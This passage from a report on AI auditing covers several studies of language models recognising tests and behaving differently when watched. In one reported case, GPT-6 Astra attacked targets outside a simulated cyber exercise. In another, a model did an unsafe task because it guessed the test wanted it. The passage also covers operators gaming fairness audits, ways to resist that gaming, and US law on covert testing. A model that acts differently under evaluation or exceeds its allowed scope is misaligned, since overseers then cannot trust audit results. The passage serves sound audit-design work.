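Laboratories were already reporting in 2025 that models often recognised tests. Li and colleagues note that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the scheming tests run by Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception. They also note that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Apollo could not rule out that Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates were partly due to this awareness. Anthropic still considered the model safe, but called the behaviour an "urgent sign" that its tests needed to be more realistic.

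Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on its next model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests used three scenarios, which involved blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. In the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), the company wrote that the model had clearly recognised all three as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic therefore did not trust the results to represent what the model would do in a real situation of this kind.

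Two OpenAI publications compare tests with real or simulated use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-5.2, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) covers a later model. The table shows their figures alongside Anthropic's.

| Model | Situation | Sign of awareness | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Traditional tests | Another copy of the model, when asked, classified the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | Williams and colleagues |
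| GPT-5.2 | Real ChatGPT conversations | Same | 5.38% | Williams and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | Two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour | Written reasoning | 1.2% and 26.8% | Williams and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | Real ChatGPT conversations | Written reasoning | 0.018% | Williams and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, at two high reasoning settings | Written reasoning | 41.1% and 50.6% | OpenAI |
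| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's automated audits | Internal activity linked to a choice | 43% | cheema |

Readers can't rank the models from these rows, because the tests and the measures differ. The choice of measure matters a lot. GPT-5.2 almost always identified a test when asked, but in some tests it rarely mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found in GPT-6 Astra were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because the model was highly aware of being tested and Apollo had three days for testing. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) similarly argues that test results in general can remain informative when models recognise the tests, as long as evaluators restrict the claims they draw from them.

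### How far behaviour shifts

Recognising a test affects an audit's result only if it changes what the model does. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of cases when it classifies the input as a likely test, and in 10% of cases otherwise. If it classifies half of an auditor's inputs and 5% of real users' inputs as likely tests, the audit will measure a violation rate of 6%, while the true rate among users is 9.6%.

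A direct way to measure how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is to tell the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which the model cheated from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The comparison is clean because only the line changed. But it covers one task and one added line, which peralice picked as the most "telling" change from an earlier post, and peralice calls the work very tentative. A model may also treat the line as a hint to behave well, whether or not it believes the line.

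Other studies compare runs where the model happened to suspect a test with runs where it did not. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, found signs of suspicion in 19% of hazardous tasks when the model gave a single reply and 6% when it controlled the robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of the signs of suspicion, acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where it suspected a test and 39% of its other runs.

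That difference doesn't show that suspicion made the model safer, because the most obviously dangerous tasks may be both the easiest to recognise as tests and the easiest to refuse. *SayDo* found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes, and one example shows how suspicion can make a model less safe. The model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, then decided that the test "probably wants the pour done" and poured.

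A model may also behave worse because it thinks the situation isn't real. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where the internet seemed to be available by accident. According to OpenAI's system card, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it was sure of that, the test exaggerates the danger. But the institute notes that in earlier real incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before doing something out of bounds.

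The laboratories' evidence on how test awareness affects behaviour overall is thin. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model writes about being tested much more than earlier models did, but that the effects on its behaviour are only modest so far. cheema complains that the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of how awareness changes what the model does, in either direction. The 43% figure can't supply that estimate, because a judge may link a choice to awareness of a test even though the model would have made the same choice without it.

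On 54,218 simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra had 53% fewer serious lapses than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. To check whether awareness of being evaluated could explain the difference, OpenAI removed the tasks where either model had written about being evaluated. Astra then had 57% fewer lapses, so written awareness doesn't account for the improvement, though awareness that the models didn't write down still could.

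In a matched-pair test, if both members look equally artificial and the model becomes more careful about bias as a result, any real gap in how it treats them will shrink. If only one member looks invented, perhaps because its name and work history don't fit together, the model can treat the two differently when it otherwise wouldn't have.

### Whether live inputs look less like tests

Benchmarks are often easy to recognise from their format. Williams and colleagues read the reasoning of the model that sorted their transcripts and found that it relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". An auditor can avoid such cues by writing to a chatbot as an ordinary customer would. The live product also supplies its own hidden instructions, search results and tools, so the auditor doesn't have to imitate them.

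Live traffic also gives a model little evidence of which conversations are tests. The model that classified nearly all tests correctly also flagged 5.38% of real conversations as tests, many of them from people trying out ChatGPT's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. If one conversation in 10,000 were planted and the model flagged every planted one, it would still flag about 540 real conversations for each planted one. A model that behaved better whenever it suspected a test would therefore also behave better for many real users.

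Planted inputs should therefore be harder for a model to recognise than benchmark questions, although none of these figures come from outsiders' tests of live products. The advantage is smaller for extreme scenarios, such as a new user who describes a crisis in the first message. The operator can also detect tests that the model misses, because a model usually sees one conversation at a time, while the operator can see that 40 accounts sent the same CV under 40 names.

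Some researchers now build tests out of real traffic. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They used about 1.3 million conversations from people who had allowed OpenAI to use their data. On all three measures of awareness, GPT-5.2's rates in these simulations were within a factor of 2.6 of its rates in real use.

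The simulations also predicted fairly well how often a model would misbehave after release. They correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half. Where the researchers could compare them with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, the simulations were right 92% of the time and the prompts 54%. But for GPT-5.4, the simulations did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. They also underestimated by a factor of 21 how often a model would use a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search.

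Agents are harder to simulate because their work depends on files and services outside the conversation. OpenAI had another model imitate those services for GPT-6 Astra's coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The comparison with the original traffic isn't exact because several models had produced it. Still, a simulation that convinces one model may not convince the next.

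More realistic tests don't always reveal more misbehaviour. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes research on Google's Gemini agents in which measured sabotage fell to almost nothing when the environment was more realistic and the agents were nudged less towards misbehaviour. The earlier tests may themselves have caused some of the sabotage they recorded. The same paper describes LURE, which replays a real session between a user and an agent and adds the test request only at the end, so almost everything the model has read is genuine.

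Outside auditors rarely have a company's logs, but they can use public ones. Williams and colleagues repeated their experiment with WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to make public. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An auditor could base planted inputs on such conversations, so that the wording and the mix of requests come from real people.

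Real traffic is least useful for finding rare failures. If something goes wrong once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including at least one case. Auditors therefore have to write inputs that make such failures more likely, but a model may well recognise a conversation designed to provoke a disaster as a test.

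## Designing tests that are hard to game

An operator that recognises a test can often pass it by changing a few answers. Auditors can make those changes easier to catch, or make it harder for the operator to know which answers to change. These designs differ most in how much help they need from the operator.

### Check queries

A check query is an input in the audit set for which the auditor already knows what answer the system gives ordinary users, whether or not that answer is right. The auditor can collect these answers beforehand by sending the inputs through the public service. If the system answers differently during the audit, the operator may be treating auditors specially.

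Suppose the operator alters m of the n answers in the audit set, and each of k check queries has a chance q of going unrecognised. An unrecognised check query is among the altered answers with probability m/n, so each one exposes the operator with probability qm/n. Godinot and colleagues combine them:

chance of catching the operator = 1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

If an operator alters 2 of 400 answers and recognises none of the 20 check queries (q = 1), the chance of detecting the changes is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or 9.5%. If the operator alters 10% of the answers, the chance is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. That 88% falls to 64% if the operator recognises half the check queries.

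If two of the 400 answers were altered, the auditor would have to know roughly 311 of the correct answers in advance to have a 95% chance of catching at least one alteration, which would leave only about 89 answers to audit.

The formula also treats every mismatch as tampering. If an honest system answers a repeated input differently 2% of the time, 20 check queries have a 33% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Auditors should choose inputs that gave the same answer several times beforehand. Godinot and colleagues suggest that people could supply the known answers instead, but then the model's honest mistakes look like tampering. With 20 check queries, a model that agrees with those people 90% of the time would raise a false alarm in 88% of audits, the same rate at which the queries catch an operator that alters 10% of its answers.

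### Hiding the audit set from the operator

The operator needs to change only a few answers because it knows which ones count. Oblivious auditing withholds that information. The protocol designed by Godinot and colleagues works like this:

1. The operator and the auditor agree on a large candidate set, such as 20,000 loan applications.
2. The operator runs its system on all of them and stores the answers. It sends the auditor a short cryptographic digest, which commits it to those answers without revealing them.
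3. The auditor picks 4,000 applications at random, adds some check queries, and retrieves only those answers without revealing which ones it chose.
4. The auditor calculates the gap between the groups and looks for altered check queries.

The third step relies on private information retrieval, a way to look up an entry in someone else's database without the owner learning which entry it was. Suppose the stored answers are 1, 0, 1, 1 and the auditor wants the third. The auditor writes the list 0, 0, 1, 0 and encrypts each number with a scheme that lets the operator do arithmetic on numbers it can't read. The operator multiplies each encrypted number by the stored answer in the same position and adds the results, computing 0×1 + 0×0 + 1×1 + 0×1 in encrypted form. Only the auditor can decrypt the total, which is 1. Every stored answer went into the sum, so the operator can't tell which one the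 auditor wanted.

The auditor could avoid the cryptography by demanding all 20,000 answers. But with private retrieval, the operator reveals no more than in an ordinary audit, which matters if the model is a trade secret.

Because the operator doesn't know which answers the auditor will retrieve, it has to make a random sample likely to pass. Let d be the gap in the candidate set, ε the tolerance, and N_min and n_min the sizes of the smaller group in the candidate set and the audit set. According to the main theorem, the operator can pass with probability at least 1 − δ by altering this many answers:

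(d − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

The square root is a safety margin. The operator needs it because the sample may show a bigger gap than the candidate set. Suppose the groups are equal in size, the tolerance is 10 percentage points, the gap is 11, and the operator wants a 95% chance of passing. The margin is 6.6 points, so the theorem gives 0.0762 × 10,000, or 762 answers.

That number is enough to pass, but it isn't a proven minimum. If about half the answers are favourable, ordinary sampling theory gives roughly 330. An operator willing to risk failing could alter only 100, which would reduce the gap in the candidate set to the tolerance and give the operator about an even chance of passing.

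| What the operator knows and does | Answers altered | Share altered | Chance that 20 check queries catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the audit set and alters the minimum | 20 of 4,000 | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| Doesn't know it and follows the theorem | 762 of 20,000 | 3.8% | 54% |
| Doesn't know it and uses ordinary sampling theory | About 330 of 20,000 | 1.7% | 28% |
| Doesn't know it and accepts an even chance of passing | 100 of 20,000 | 0.5% | 9.5% |

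Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to models trained on three real datasets. In each case the operator wanted to hide half of its gap and have an 80% chance of passing, and the candidate set was twice the size of the audit set. These are three of the seven comparisons, with 50 check queries:

| Decision and groups compared | Answers altered if the audit set is known | Answers altered if it is hidden | Caught if known | Caught if hidden |
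|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card default, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| Criminal reoffending, by race | 39 | 156 | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Detection roughly doubles, but this depends heavily on the set-up. In all seven comparisons, the safety margin was wider than the tolerance, so the theorem could not guarantee the operator its 80% no matter how many answers the operator altered. The calculations therefore assume that the operator removes the entire gap. The tolerance was half the gap, so removing the entire gap means altering twice the share of answers needed to reach the tolerance, which accounts for the doubling. In the hate-speech case, detection stayed low because the gap was under one percentage point and the smaller group made up only 8% of the candidate set.

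Retrieval takes little computing time. For a database of 128 KiB, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, each lookup took about a millisecond after the initial preparation. At 8 GiB, it took 3.6 seconds. The operator also has to run its system on the whole candidate set, which in the loan example is five times as many inputs as the auditor looks at.

The main limitation is that the operator must agree to the candidate set, label it and run the protocol, so a regulator would probably have to compel it to cooperate. The operator also knows that an audit is happening and could run a fairer model on all 20,000 applications than it runs for customers. The retrieval protocol can't detect this substitution, but check queries whose answers came from the public service can, as long as the operator doesn't recognise them.

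### Knowing the right answers

Auditors sometimes know the right answer even if they don't know the system's normal answer. A lending regulator, for example, might have records of who repaid past loans. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) use such records to detect tampering. An operator that changes answers to look fair will usually make some of them wrong, so the auditor flags any operator whose error rate is implausibly high.

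Suppose an auditor has 1,000 past applicants, 500 in each of two groups, and the lender's real model is wrong about 150 of them. To hide a gap of 10 percentage points, the lender has to alter 50 answers. If it picks them at random, about 42 or 43 right answers become wrong and 7 or 8 wrong answers become right. The errors rise to about 185, and an auditor who flags anything above 170 will catch the lender. But the lender could alter only the answers its model was least sure about. If half of those were wrong, the total stays at about 150 and the lender passes.

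The researchers found that operators could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points in tests on US census records and photographs of celebrities. When the model had to say whether a celebrity was smiling, the gap operators could hide shrank towards zero as the audit set grew. Models rarely make mistakes on this task, so the auditor can set a strict limit on errors. In the other three cases, which included predicting whether someone had a job, operators could still hide part of the gap from audits of up to 5,000 inputs.

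The auditor has to keep the records private, because an operator that knows them can look for answers that are both fair and accurate enough to pass. The researchers prove that the operator will always find some if an honest, fair model could have passed. The method also fails if the true outcomes show no gap between the groups, because making the answers fairer then doesn't conflict with making them accurate.

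### Models that change after the audit

Even if every answer in an audit is genuine, the operator can switch models afterward. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, consider an operator that does this but keeps its answers to the tested inputs the same, in case the auditor repeats them. They call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate of the fairness gap would stay within a set error for every model the operator could switch to without changing those answers.

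A random sample can give an accurate estimate without meeting that standard. Suppose an auditor tests 100 of a group's 200 members and the system approves 50 of them, giving an estimated approval rate of 50%. The operator could then lower the group's actual rate to 25% by rejecting everyone the auditor didn't test, or raise it to 75% by approving them all.

The auditor can do much better if the operator discloses what kind of model it uses. If a lender approves everyone above some income, an auditor can sort 1,000 applicants by income and find the cut-off with about ten queries, halving the range each time. The lender then can't change its decision on any of the 1,000 without contradicting an earlier answer or using another kind of model. For more complicated models, Yan and Zhang describe the best possible sequence of queries, but finding it takes too much computation to be practical. They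 also propose a faster method that comes close, though it requires the auditor to train many models of the same kind.

This advantage disappears when the model is flexible enough to fit any set of answers. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that no way of choosing inputs then beats random sampling, because the answer to one input reveals nothing about the others. The range of gaps that the operator could still produce is

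2 − (share of group A tested + share of group B tested)

A gap can lie between −1 and 1, a range of 2. Testing 10% of each group narrows that range to 1.8, and narrowing it to 0.1 would require testing 95% of each group.

The researchers also measured how much accuracy an operator would lose by choosing a hard-to-audit version of its model. In experiments on three small tabular datasets, the loss was usually below 1%. On the two larger datasets, however, the versions an honest operator would choose for their accuracy were fairly easy to audit.

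*Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) calculates how much unfairness an operator can always add after an audit. Suppose a lender approves 600 of the 1,000 people in group A and 500 of the 1,000 in group B. It could widen the gap in approval rates by approving any of the 400 rejected members of A or rejecting any of the 500 approved members of B, for 900 possible changes in all. An auditor with 400 queries can block at most 400 of them. The other 500 would each add 0.1 percentage points, so the gap could grow from 10 points to 60 even if the auditor had chosen the best 400 inputs to test.

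These are worst cases. The operator could add less unfairness when Verma and colleagues limited it to ordinary logistic regression models and neural networks. An operator that behaved so differently outside the tested inputs would also fail a second audit that used new ones. Auditors can check for a change of model with less effort by using a fingerprint, a set of inputs chosen because different models answer them differently. In the doctoral thesis *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, Godinot finds that a simple fingerprint does at least as well as most published ones. A change in the answers doesn't show that the operator did anything wrong, since companies update their models all the time, but the auditor can use it to decide when to test again.

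### What each assumption gives the operator

Many of these methods get stronger guarantees by assuming more about the operator or the auditor. *Fade to grey* (Le Merrer and Tredan, 2026), an opinion article, argues that every added assumption also gives the operator something to exploit, and calls this the audit's attack surface. If a guarantee depends on the operator using a simple model, the operator can declare a simple model and deploy a flexible one. If a method works only for one kind of model, the operator can escape it by switching to another kind.

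One recommendation is that auditors assume as little as possible and have some outside means of verifying what they do assume, such as legal powers to inspect the operator's servers. It doesn't go as far as assuming nothing, because audits with only black-box access need many queries and are easy to manipulate.

The argument is strongest against assumptions that depend on the operator's word, such as the type of model it declares. It is weaker when the auditor controls whether the assumption holds. A regulator can keep its loan records secret without trusting the lender, although the lender may guess what they contain if they resemble a public dataset. In oblivious auditing, the digest lets the auditor verify that the operator hasn't changed its stored answers, but the protocol doesn't verify that customers would get the same answers.

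### Designs that need no cooperation

Outside auditors usually can't compel an operator to do anything, so they have to make their tests hard to recognise or compare the results with something the operator can't easily alter.

The simplest precaution is to give no warning. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that regulators currently have to notify platforms before an audit, which gives a platform time to substitute another model. Sending inputs one at a time also helps. An operator that receives the whole audit set at once can work out which answers to alter before it replies. If the inputs arrive over several weeks, it has to answer the early ones without knowing what the final gap will be. The drawback is that the system may change for ordinary reasons during those weeks.

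A regulator that must give notice of an audit can quietly send some inputs before announcing it, if the law allows it, and repeat them once the audit is official. If the answers change by more than the system's normal variation, the operator may have prepared for the audit.

Using many independent testers makes a test harder to spot, because no single account or network sends a suspicious number of similar inputs. It also lets organisations combine results from cases they can't share. A hospital that can't publish its patients' records can still test a model on them and report four numbers: how many cases it sent from each of two groups, and how many in each group got a favourable answer. Adding up everyone's counts gives the same difference in favourable-answer rates between the two groups as a single audit of all the cases.

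A tester may secretly work for the operator. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) had 20 honest auditors test how a language model classified online comments about Christians and Muslims as toxic or not. The true gap between the two groups was 0.23. When everyone reported once, adding two auditors who invented their counts was enough to make the model appear fair. Discarding unusual reports doesn't solve the problem, because honest auditors with unusual cases also produce them.

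The Auditopus system has auditors report in rounds, with a fixed number of queries in each, and compares every new report with the same auditor's earlier ones. It gives the new report a weight of 1/(1 + S)², where S is the largest discrepancy in standard deviations, up to a cap. Suppose an auditor has reported favourable answers for 100 of 200 cases from one group, then reports 40 out of 40. The expected number was 20, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, so S is about 6.3 and the new report gets about one-fiftieth of full weight, or more if S is capped below 6.3. An honest auditor drawing at random from the same records would rarely produce such a jump.

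When 23% of auditors were dishonest, the estimated gap was off by 0.02 to 0.05, while other methods of combining reports were off by up to 0.26. Even when 49% were dishonest, no very or moderately unfair model passed as fair. Verdicts on models just outside the tolerance were harder to protect, because a small shift in the estimate changes them.

The defence worked because the simulated attackers kept adjusting their numbers to cancel out the honest reports. A dishonest auditor who told the same lie in every round would look consistent, and only the fixed number of queries per round would limit the damage. Biswas and colleagues also assume that the operator can't tell audit queries from ordinary traffic. Spreading the queries among many testers makes this assumption more plausible, but their experiments don't test it.

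Auditors can also compare what they see with what ordinary users see, for example by using records that volunteers donate. This is particularly useful when the operator provides a special interface for audits, because the operator controls everything that interface returns. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor who relies on such an interface alone can't detect manipulated answers that meet the fairness standard. The paper cites research that found significant differences between TikTok's official interface for researchers and its public one during the 2024 European elections.

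The two sources rarely match perfectly, even if the operator is honest. The users' records may give names but not genders, for example, so the auditor has to guess. If the auditor's method of matching the sources is right with probability p, and the operator alters a share r of the answers, the expected rate of mismatches is

r × p + (1 − r) × (1 − p)

With p = 94.2%, an honest operator produces mismatches in 5.8% of comparisons, and one that alters 10% of its answers produces them in 14.6%. Over 127 comparisons, that is about 7 mismatches for the honest operator and 19 for the dishonest one. An auditor who flags any operator with more than 12 mismatches would wrongly accuse the honest one less than 5% of the time and catch the dishonest one more than 90% of the time. In the researchers' experiment, which used income data and inferred gender from names with 94.2% accuracy, 127 comparisons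 out of 750 queries gave a 70% chance of detecting the manipulation.

The auditor has to measure p independently. If the operator can persuade the auditor that 15% of records normally fail to match, it can alter 10% of its answers without raising suspicion.

### Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

A cryptographic proof can establish some facts about a model that no number of queries can. The operator first commits to a model by publishing a digest of it, much as it commits to stored answers in an oblivious audit. It can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular answer came from running that model on a particular input, without revealing the model. An operator that secretly used a cheaper model for some requests could not produce valid proofs for them.

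Godinot and colleagues describe several uses of this approach. Researchers have built proofs that a company trained a decision tree, a simple kind of model, under a fairness rule. They have also built proofs that let an outsider audit a model without seeing it or its data. A more recent system certifies fairness on the data a model receives after deployment, which addresses the concern that auditors and customers may get different models. All of these require the operator's active cooperation and may add a lot of computation.

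Secure hardware offers a similar assurance. The operator runs its model in a protected part of a processor, which signs a statement identifying the software it has loaded. The auditor has to trust the processor's manufacturer, and the operator has to install the right equipment.

Neither technology shows that the certified program behaves well. Volkswagen's engine software was written to recognise emissions tests, so a proof that the cars ran that software would have been valid even though the software cheated. Likewise, a language model that behaves better when its input looks like a test could pass with a valid proof for every answer.

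A proof also covers only what the operator includes in it. If a recruitment company certifies its language model but not the filter that screens CVs first, the proof doesn't cover the applicants the filter rejected. A proof of fairness on a chosen dataset doesn't show that the dataset resembles the company's real applicants. And if only auditors receive proofs, the company could use another model for everyone else. To prevent this, customers' software would have to receive and check proofs too, or the auditor would need some way to confirm that the certificate covers every decision.

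### Comparing the designs

Auditors can combine most of these designs. Check queries are particularly useful alongside oblivious auditing, which forces the operator to alter more answers but can't detect the alterations by itself.

| Design | Cooperation needed from the operator | Main cost | Gaming it resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check queries | None | Collecting stable answers from the public service | Altering many answers |
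| Oblivious auditing | High: it must label a large candidate set and run the protocol | Extra runs of the operator's system | Altering only the answers that count |
| Private records of right answers | None | Collecting records and keeping them secret | Alterations that noticeably reduce accuracy |
| Manipulation-proof auditing | Some: it must disclose the type of model truthfully | Heavy computation, and very many queries for flexible models | Switching models after the audit |
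| Unannounced timing | None | Slower tests, during which the system may change | Preparing for a known date or a known batch of inputs |
| Many independent testers | None | Recruiting testers and checking their reports | Recognising auditors by their accounts or volume of queries |
| Comparison with users' results | None, beyond any audit interface | Recruiting volunteers and measuring ordinary mismatches | Giving auditors different answers from users |
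| Cryptographic proofs | High | Potentially heavy computation for each proof | Replacing the model the operator committed to |
| Secure hardware | High | Special equipment and trust in its manufacturer | Running different software from the certified version |

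## When the law allows covert testing

Many tests work only if the operator doesn't know about them, so the auditor usually has to lie. The auditor may invent an applicant, give a false date of birth, or open 40 accounts where the contract allows one. The legal risk depends on both who runs the test and what they send. A professor in Boston, a fair-housing group preparing a lawsuit and a European regulator could all plant the same CV and be subject to quite different rules.

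### Independent testers in the United States

American auditors have long worried about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking statute from the 1980s that makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. Many websites ban false accounts in their terms of service. If authorisation depends on those terms, opening a test account is a federal crime.

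In a 2014 paper, Christian Sandvig favored recruiting people over using test accounts, partly because of this law. In 2016 he challenged the law in court with other researchers and a journalism group. By the end of the case, only the computer scientists Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove still had a live claim. They planned to create fictitious job seekers and vacancies on sites such as LinkedIn and Monster to see whether race, gender or age affected how the sites ranked candidates.

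In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that this plan would not break the CFAA. He reasoned that terms of service give people poor notice of what is criminal because they are long, subject to change and rarely read. Enforcing them through criminal law could also turn every website into "its own criminal jurisdiction". He read the law to mean that a tester accesses a site without authorisation only by getting past an "authentication gate", such as a password that keeps out everyone but a particular user. Under that reading, testers who log in to accounts they created themselves are not accessing the site without authorisation.

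Bates then dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the First Amendment protects audits. He also left open whether testers may gain access using a real business's details, as Wilson had once done on the jobs site CareerBuilder, and whether a letter telling a particular person to stay away makes their later visits unauthorised. A district court's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

Fourteen months later, the Supreme Court read the law similarly in the case of Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant who had searched a licence-plate database for money. He was allowed to use the database, but only for police work. The court held, by six votes to three, that misusing information you are allowed to access doesn't violate the CFAA. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that the court treated authorisation as a gate that is either up or down, whatever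 the person's reasons for wanting access.

In a footnote to the judgment, the court declined to decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts can count too. In the Congressional Research Service's example, an employee who plays a game on a computer meant for business use is safe, but one who opens a games folder that company policy puts off limits might not be. By the same logic, breaking a recruitment site's rule against test CVs looks safe, while breaking a rule that researchers may not open accounts at all is riskier. Other passages in the judgment point against counting contracts as gates, because they describe the offence as a kind of trespass or hacking.

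In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. It also said that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites is not enough by itself to justify charges. The statement about fictional accounts is more useful to most auditors, because the one about security research covers people looking for a "security flaw or vulnerability", and a preference for men's CVs may not count as one. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the security company HackerOne, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research.

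The policy restrains prosecutors but not companies, which can bring civil claims under the same statute if they can show enough loss. The department can also change the policy. Bates had refused to treat earlier guidance of this kind as removing the threat of prosecution.

### Contracts, filters and fraud

A careful tester who uses their own accounts is therefore unlikely to face hacking charges, but the company can still sue them for breach of contract. That happened to hiQ, a data company that won early rounds against LinkedIn over the CFAA. In 2022 a federal court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping profiles and by using contractors who created false ones, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

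hiQ was running a business on LinkedIn's data. A researcher with 20 test accounts would usually cause much less loss, and contract damages are meant to compensate for loss. An older case about false CVs gives some idea of the difference. Two ABC television reporters used them to get jobs at Food Lion, a supermarket chain, and secretly filmed how it handled meat. A jury awarded the company more than $5.5 million in punitive damages, but after a federal appeals court ruled in 1999, only $2 was left. The fraud claim failed because Food Lion couldn't show that relying on the CVs had cost it anything, and the court refused to compensate it for the bad publicity. Even so, the case took years, which many small research groups could not afford.

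Chatbots' terms can be harder to interpret than those of jobs sites. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Google's terms banned fake personas that mislead others. All five companies banned some form of platform abuse, which often included breaching a model's guardrails. Davidson and colleagues conclude that these terms would prohibit testing how easily guardrails fail, however important the research. They propose a standard addendum that would permit genuine research with ethical oversight.

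An invented voter who asks for advice is a less clear case. The profile is fake, but it misleads only the software, and a ban on deceiving "others" may not have been meant to cover that. A company can also cite its terms to attack evidence from a test. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, it relied on prompts that had made ChatGPT reproduce its articles, and OpenAI accused the newspaper of paying someone to hack OpenAI's products. AI Snake Oil's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* cites this dispute as a sign that testers face real legal risks.

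Most companies can stop unwanted testing without going to court, by closing the researcher's account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report that AI companies have suspended researchers without warning, reasons or a chance to appeal. A researcher who loses access to a model also loses it for their other projects. Some researchers respond to this risk by studying milder problems, or by waiting to see what happens to whoever tests first.

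Testers also have to consider section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Reddit's suit against Perplexity relies on it. Researchers worried that the section might also apply to someone who uses prompts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards, so they asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the request covered research on biased, sexually explicit or infringing outputs.

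The U.S. Copyright Office refused the proposed exemption for AI security research in October 2024, but its reason helped the researchers. Shira Perlmutter, who led the Office, said their difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201. An official quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) said the refusal was not a judgment on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that an industry group welcomed this as confirmation that such research techniques don't violate the section. The decision did not address suspended accounts, and an exemption wouldn't have either. The Office began its next round of exemptions in 2026.

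In *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025) consider the remaining risk, fraud, to be neglected. They had planned to test commercial age checks by having people wear simple disguises and show various identity cards. They designed the study to avoid unauthorised access, but then found that anti-fraud law was the real obstacle.

Federal wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property through false statements. A tester who asks whether a flat is available obtains only an answer. The risk rises if the false profile obtains something of value, such as a loan or a new customer's discount. Paying the money back may not help, because the Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that someone can commit wire fraud without meaning to cause a financial loss. Using a forged identity card, or a real person's details,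 can break separate laws. Those laws limit who can test whether a 15-year-old could pass an age check with an altered card.

### Testers who want to sue

An auditor who finds discrimination may want to sue the company. A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, meaning the defendant's conduct must have concretely injured them. A tester who asked about a flat without wanting to rent it may not seem to have lost anything.

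The Supreme Court dealt with this in *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982). A fair-housing group in Virginia had sent Sylvia Coleman, who was Black, and Kent Willis, who was white, to ask Havens about apartments. The company told Coleman it had none and told Willis it had some. The Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful information about whether a home is available, regardless of race. The lie had therefore injured Coleman, even though she never intended to rent. Willis had been told the truth, so he couldn't sue on that ground.

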